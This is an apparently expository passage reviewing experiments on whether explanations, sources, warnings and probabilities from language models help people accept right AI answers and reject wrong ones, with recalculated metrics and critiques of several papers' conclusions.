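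Advice doesn't always help, even when it is informative. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who wrongly treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know. Suppose a reader and an AI both suspect a review is fake because it is full of superlatives. The reader may take the AI's verdict as a second reason for suspicion, although it rests on the same evidence, and become too confident to notice signs that the review is genuine. Under some conditions in the model, people decide better without the advice. Researchers should therefore compare the person with advice, the person alone and the AI alone before recommending any of them.

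A person can also beat the AI in a small experiment by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right in seven cases out of ten, someone who accepts seven of its answers at random has an 18% chance of outscoring it. If there are 100 cases, the AI is right 60% of the time and the person accepts 95 answers at random, the chance is still about 31%.

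## Testing explanations written by language models

Many of the AI systems in earlier experiments sort things into categories and can offer little more than highlighted words or similar photographs to explain their answers. A language model usually gives written reasons for its answer without being asked. Researchers can still measure whether people accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones, but they have to change the procedure.

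### What is different about a language model

People often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so recording an initial decision means making them guess, which was also a problem with the fake hotel reviews. In other tasks, such as drafting a letter, there is no initial decision to record.

A language model can also argue for almost any answer on request, whereas a classifier's highlights are calculated from the classifier itself. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each of 12 questions was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It did so every time, and only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves.

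Users may see several kinds of explanation. Models such as DeepSeek R1 show a reasoning trace, the long working they write before answering. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of the trace instead. A model can also justify an answer after it has been given, even one from a different model. None of these texts has to describe how the model reached its answer. This is less of a problem for a test of reliance, because an unfaithful explanation can still contain a mistake that reveals a wrong answer. But people may react differently to each kind of text, so researchers should say which kind they showed.

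Another problem is that a long answer can contain both right and wrong claims. Law, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot that analyses visits to an online shop in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. The chatbot might report that 67.3% of South African mobile visitors put something in their basket and that 31.3% of all such visitors did so but never checked out. The researchers had people rate one claim at a time, because a single rating of the whole answer wouldn't show which figures they believed.

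People may also skip a long explanation, so some experiments make them slow down. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* describes an interface that showed each explanation word by word and withheld the response buttons until the end. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants had to spend at least 20 seconds on each car.

Most experiments use saved responses, so participants can't ask follow-up questions. This may matter less than expected. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT freely. When its first answer was wrong, people's final answers agreed with it in 9 of 13 cases. Participants then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or challenging the answer, and gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases.

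### Asking people whether the answer is right

Studies that adapt reliance tests to language models usually show people a question, the AI's answer and an explanation, and ask whether the answer is correct, without requiring them to answer the question themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), participants first say whether they know the answer, might work it out given time, or can't solve the problem. Only those who say they know it record an answer before seeing the AI's.

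If accepting an answer means judging it correct, the judgments give three scores:

precision = right answers accepted / all answers accepted

recall = right answers accepted / all right answers

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

Suppose people see 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and accept 75 of the right ones and 54 of the wrong ones. Their recall is 75%. They accept 129 answers in all, so their precision is 75/129, or 58%, and their false trust is 54/129, or 42%.

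False trust is 100% minus precision, and it is easy to confuse with the over-reliance rate. The over-reliance rate here is 54%, because it divides the 54 mistakes by all the wrong answers instead of all the accepted ones. False trust also depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If the same people had seen 172 right answers and 28 wrong ones, and accepted them at the same rates, their false trust would have been about 10%, even though they would be no better at judging answers. So we can't compare false trust between studies unless the AI was about equally accurate in both.

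A very cautious person can also have low false trust. Someone who accepts only the few answers they already know to be right has none, but their recall is close to zero.

For questions with more than two possible answers, *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure called error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one. People could reject every wrong answer from the AI and still have an error recovery of zero if they always chose another wrong answer.

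Asking people to judge whether an answer is correct probably makes them more critical than usual. Palod and colleagues also reminded participants that each misjudgment would cost them 25 cents. A chatbot user who wants an answer gets no such prompting, and may well accept more wrong answers than participants do.

### Five ways of justifying an exam answer

Palod and colleagues gave each of 125 high-school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most couldn't solve the problems. The researchers chose the problems so that half of DeepSeek R1's answers were wrong.

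The five groups had 25 people each. One group saw only R1's answer, another also saw its full reasoning trace, and another saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini. The other two groups read explanations by a different model, DeepSeek V3. One of these groups read arguments that the answer was right, and the other read arguments for and against it.

| | Answer alone | Reasoning trace | Summary of trace | Case for the answer | Arguments for and against |
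|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (recall) | 60.9% | 76.0% | 64.6% | 75.0% | 67.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 54.2% | 54.0% | 51.0% | 58.0% | 46.9% |
| Difference, in points | 6.7 | 22.0 | 13.6 | 17.0 | 20.8 |
| False trust | 47.3% | 41.9% | 43.6% | 43.9% | 40.9% |
| Accuracy of judgments | 53.8% | 60.4% | 56.2% | 58.3% | 60.4% |

The row of differences isn't in the paper. It could be off by a point or so, because the paper's tables give slightly different figures for recall.

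Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations led to the same accuracy in different ways. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who read traces accepted far more right answers and about as many wrong ones, while those who read two-sided explanations accepted somewhat more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

The two groups were equally accurate only because the AI was right half the time. If it had been right 86% of the time and people had accepted answers at the same rates, accuracy would have been about 72% with traces and 66% with two-sided explanations. If it had been right 20% of the time, the figures would have been 52% and 56%.

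Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support that contrast. Traces didn't lead people to accept more wrong answers, and the gap between how often people accepted right answers and wrong ones was about as large with traces as with two-sided explanations. Summaries also led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, an effect the paper credits only to two-sided explanations.

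The paper also reports F0.5, which combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight. It lists 0.606 for two-sided explanations and 0.589 for traces. But its reported precision (57.9%) and recall (76.0%) for traces give an F0.5 of 0.608, so two-sided explanations had no lead on this score either. They differed instead in that people didn't accept more answers overall.

The groups were too small to settle any of this, and the results come without significance tests. With 25 people judging eight answers each, the rise in accuracy from 53.8% to 60.4% has a standard error of about 5 points, even if we treat all the judgments as independent. The 7-point gap in wrong answers accepted between traces and two-sided explanations is about one standard error. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and the AI was wrong on two of those, so half of each group's judgments of wrong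 answers concern the same two problems.

Participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said it had for 83% of the one-sided cases, which a different model had written afterward, compared with 56.5% of the traces, the only texts R1 produced while working on the problem. Finding a trace helpful seems to have been a poor guide to whether the answer was right. People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't, but they judged correctly 56% of the time when they found it helpful and 67% of the time when they didn't.

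The best explanation may depend on what people already know. People who said they might solve a problem given time were most accurate with two-sided explanations (64%, against 47% with the answer alone). People who said they couldn't solve it did slightly better with traces (59%) than with two-sided explanations (57%). Those who said they knew the answer did best with no explanation (80%) and worst with two-sided explanations (62%), perhaps because the arguments against a right answer made them doubt something they knew. These differences are uncertain, because splitting such small groups by familiarity leaves few judgments in each.

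### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment, in which 308 Americans answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Before answering each one, they saw a response from an imaginary AI called Theta, which was wrong on half of the questions. Theta gave its answer alone or with an explanation, three links to sources, or both. Everyone saw each of these four kinds of response twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

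| | Answer alone | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Difference, in points | −11.0 | −4.6 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Right overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

The last two rows follow from the published figures. People who saw only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

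Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. The evidence is much stronger for right answers, where agreement rose by 11 points. Agreement with wrong answers rose by 4.6 points, with a standard error of about 3 points. On these figures, explanations didn't make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The paper reports a significant interaction between explanations and the correctness of Theta's answer, but the outcome in that test is whether the participant was right. An explanation that made people agree with everything would also produce this interaction, because people would be right more often when Theta was right and less often when it was wrong. Testing whether people can tell Theta's right answers from its wrong ones requires using agreement with Theta as the outcome. On that measure, sources significantly helped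 people tell them apart (p = 0.002), while the paper reports no significant interaction for explanations.

People rated bad explanations as highly as good ones. Adding an explanation raised their rating of how well the response justified its answer from 2.6 to 5.5 out of 7 when the answer was right, and from 2.8 to 5.5 when it was wrong. Explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65% to 28%.

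People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%, p = 0.002). One contradictory explanation stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The contradictions arose by accident in three questions, though, and those questions may differ from the other nine in other ways. No explanation of a right answer contradicted itself, so we don't know whether a contradiction would also make people less likely to agree with right answers.

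### Making the argument more persuasive

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o's predictions were right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the model's prediction, and the others also read an explanation that the researchers had prompted the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

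Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had expected more persuasion to raise reliance and lower accuracy. Reliance was significantly higher with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, but it declined with extreme persuasion, perhaps because the exaggerated language made people suspicious. The extra decision time came mainly from the extreme explanations, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared.

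The finding that much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions comes from an exploratory analysis. About 31% of the people who saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation scored higher than the AI, compared with 23% of those who read a persuasive explanation, though this difference wasn't significant. Everyone learned after each decision whether they had been right, but they may have had too few chances to learn which explanations to doubt, since each person made only 20 decisions and the AI was wrong in about six.

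The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows that a headline score can improve with very little change in discrimination. The experiment asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Some people saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the separate assessments. Half of each group also got written explanations. The advice was right for 75% of the cars.

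| | Combined advice | Combined, explained | Separate advice added | Separate, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 67.8% | 71.9% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 43.8% | 40.0% | 36.4% | 35.4% |
| Right decisions (the paper's "appropriate reliance") | 61.8% | 63.9% | 63.1% | 66.9% |

Across both kinds of advice, explanations raised the acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, which was significant. The rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, which wasn't. The paper's main score is simply the share of right decisions, and three-quarters of the advice was right. The gain of 4.7 points on right advice therefore counts three times as much as the loss of 2.3 points on wrong advice:

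0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 2.9 points

If the AI had been right about only a third of the cars, the same changes in behaviour would have produced no gain. For people who saw only the combined advice, the explanation raised acceptance of right and wrong advice almost equally (by 4.1 and 3.8 points). Anyone who accepted all the advice would have decided correctly 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups did.

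The separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications could have helped people notice doubtful advice, but people responded to them mainly when the two agreed. People followed the combined advice more often in those cases, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed.

### Warnings, highlighting and hidden answers

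If an explanation makes people accept too much advice, a designer might add something to slow them down. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three such additions on 400 people, 397 of whom passed the attention checks. Participants answered two logic questions from the US law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw GPT-4o's advice and answered again, a two-stage protocol that few experiments on language models use. Half the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

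Everyone read an explanation with the advice. One group also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. Another saw red shading on words the model had given a low probability. The last group read advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out. The table shows the results for the logic questions.

| | Explained advice | Disclaimer | Shaded words | Hidden answer |
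|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Resisted wrong advice | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Sum minus 1 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Ratio reported in the paper | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

Bo and colleagues call the two scores relative LLM reliance and relative self-reliance (RSR), but their RSR differs from Schemmer and colleagues' version. It includes cases where the person and the advice were both wrong, and counts keeping the wrong answer as a success. People's first answers were right only 36% of the time, so many of the successes it counts must be wrong answers that people kept.

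The ratio divides the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means people switch to both at the same rate, but a high ratio doesn't guarantee useful behaviour. Someone who follows 2% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice has a ratio of 2, higher than any of the groups, while ignoring nearly all the advice.

Shading and hidden answers made people resist significantly more wrong advice, but people also seemed to follow less of the right advice. The disclaimer was the only addition that significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04). This result comes from two logic questions and is one of 36 comparisons in the same table, about two of which would fall below 0.05 by chance alone. No group improved significantly on the beans. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that a disclaimer might stop working once people have seen it many times.

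Hiding the answers worked badly in the bean-estimation task. If we count moving an estimate more than halfway towards the advice as relying on it, people relied on helpful advice 45% of the time when answers were hidden and 80% when they were shown. Hiding the answers raised the rate at which people resisted unhelpful advice from 39% to 55%, but they still followed it 45% of the time, as often as they followed helpful advice. Many probably didn't think the arithmetic needed to find the hidden answer was worth doing.

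On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or ignored the advice than after they made the right choice (p = 0.02). People who saw the shading resisted more wrong advice, but the shaded advice got significantly lower ratings for accuracy and helpfulness than the plain version.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments and found that the best form of support depended on the task. In the first, 27 students solved puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could revise their answer after each. This design separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice without needing another group. Each block of puzzles ended once a participant had disagreed with the AI four times, which is a good way to collect enough relevant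 cases from each person without tiring them.

People's accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. Some explanations were written by a language model, and others were heat maps showing which parts of the picture had influenced the AI's answer. The sample was too small to separate the effects of the two types.

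The second experiment had 100 participants in five groups of 20. Everyone worked on ten puzzles, and the AI was right on six. People who read a written explanation with the AI's answer accepted 84.2% of its right answers and recovered from 16.2% of its errors (13 of 80). People who instead saw the probability that the AI gave to each option accepted 75.8% of its right answers and recovered from 37.5% of its errors (30 of 80).

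The first version of the paper called the differences in recovery highly significant and concluded that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from errors. But it printed the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy. The accuracy comparison included people without AI, who had no AI errors to recover from. Their accuracy was 24.6%, far below everyone else's, which would make almost any overall test of accuracy significant.

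In the revised version, the overall difference in recovery isn't significant (p = 0.055), and none of the additions improved accuracy significantly over the AI's answer alone. Cohen and colleagues now call the advantage of probabilities descriptive. With groups of 20, it's unclear whether the difference is real.

The third experiment gave 80 people ten law-school logic questions, again with six right answers from the AI. Here written explanations did best.

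| | Answer alone | Language model's explanation | Expert's explanation | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 62.5% | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.0% |
| Recovered from errors | 27.5% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 35.0% |
| Accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% | 55.5% | 47.0% |

People who read the language model's explanations accepted more right answers and recovered from more wrong ones, so they weren't just deferring to the AI more. They also scored well above the AI's score of 60%. The logic questions are short written arguments, so a reader can compare an explanation with the question line by line, but to check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, people have to translate it back into shapes.

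The contrast could have other causes. The probabilities for the puzzles were often spread over several options, while the language model was often almost certain of its wrong answers to the logic questions. The two experiments also used different models and explanations, and Cohen and colleagues say they can't isolate the cause. They didn't calculate beforehand how many participants they needed. All the participants were university students in science or engineering, who may be better than most people at following an argument.

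Ratings were less misleading here than in the meal and pension experiments. People gave the highest average trust ratings to the forms that did best on each task, which were probabilities on the puzzles and the language model's explanations on the logic questions.

### What has helped people catch errors

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted wrong answers less often when they saw arguments on both sides, but chance could easily explain the difference. In the earlier experiment on reviews and law-school questions, arguments for the AI's two most likely answers didn't significantly improve accuracy, though those participants also saw the AI's confidence.

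The effect of two-sided explanations probably depends on the quality of the case against the answer. Palod and colleagues print one such case against a right answer to a calculus problem. It lists mistakes that someone could have made, such as forgetting to halve the result, but doesn't identify any actual error. A reader who notices that the objections are hypothetical has a reason to accept the answer. But a convincing false objection could lead people to reject right answers, so researchers should test two-sided explanations again whenever they change the model that writes them.

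The evidence for checkable sources is firmer. Kim and colleagues had more participants than either the Palod or the Cohen study, preregistered their analysis, and found a significant interaction on agreement. But their sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support the claim, and such citations could make reliance less appropriate.

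Sources also help less than they might because people rarely open them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who opened none of the sources provided and 19.5% when Theta gave no sources. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and they spent about twice as long on each question. Most of them still agreed with the wrong answer.

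A source may be more useful if people can check it at a glance. Law and colleagues designed citations that let users hover over a number in a chatbot's answer to see how the system calculated it, step by step, without reading any code. The researchers tested these citations in two experiments with 90 people each. When every claim was right, people rated them as more accurate with the citations than with no explanation. When some claims were wrong, people rated the wrong ones as less accurate with the citations than with program code or no explanation.

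Appropriate reliance requires this pattern, but the experiments measured how accurate people thought the claims were, not what they did with them. The right and wrong claims also come from separate experiments. The second experiment was based on a fact-checking tool that highlights wrong claims in red, so some of the effect may come from people believing the tool rather than checking the figures.

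Stated probabilities can help only if they are lower when the AI is wrong. That may be why they seemed to help with the visual puzzles but did not improve accuracy on the logic questions over showing the answer alone. Probabilities for single words, like those behind Bo and colleagues' red shading, partly reflect how many ways a sentence could be phrased, so they can be low when the model's conclusion is very probable, or high when it is not.

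Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the answers would have been under a rule that didn't require people to interpret the probabilities. The rule accepts the AI's answer when its top two probabilities are far apart and otherwise uses the person's answer. Accuracy on the puzzles would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for people who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The calculation reuses those 20 people's answers, so the rule still needs a test with new participants.
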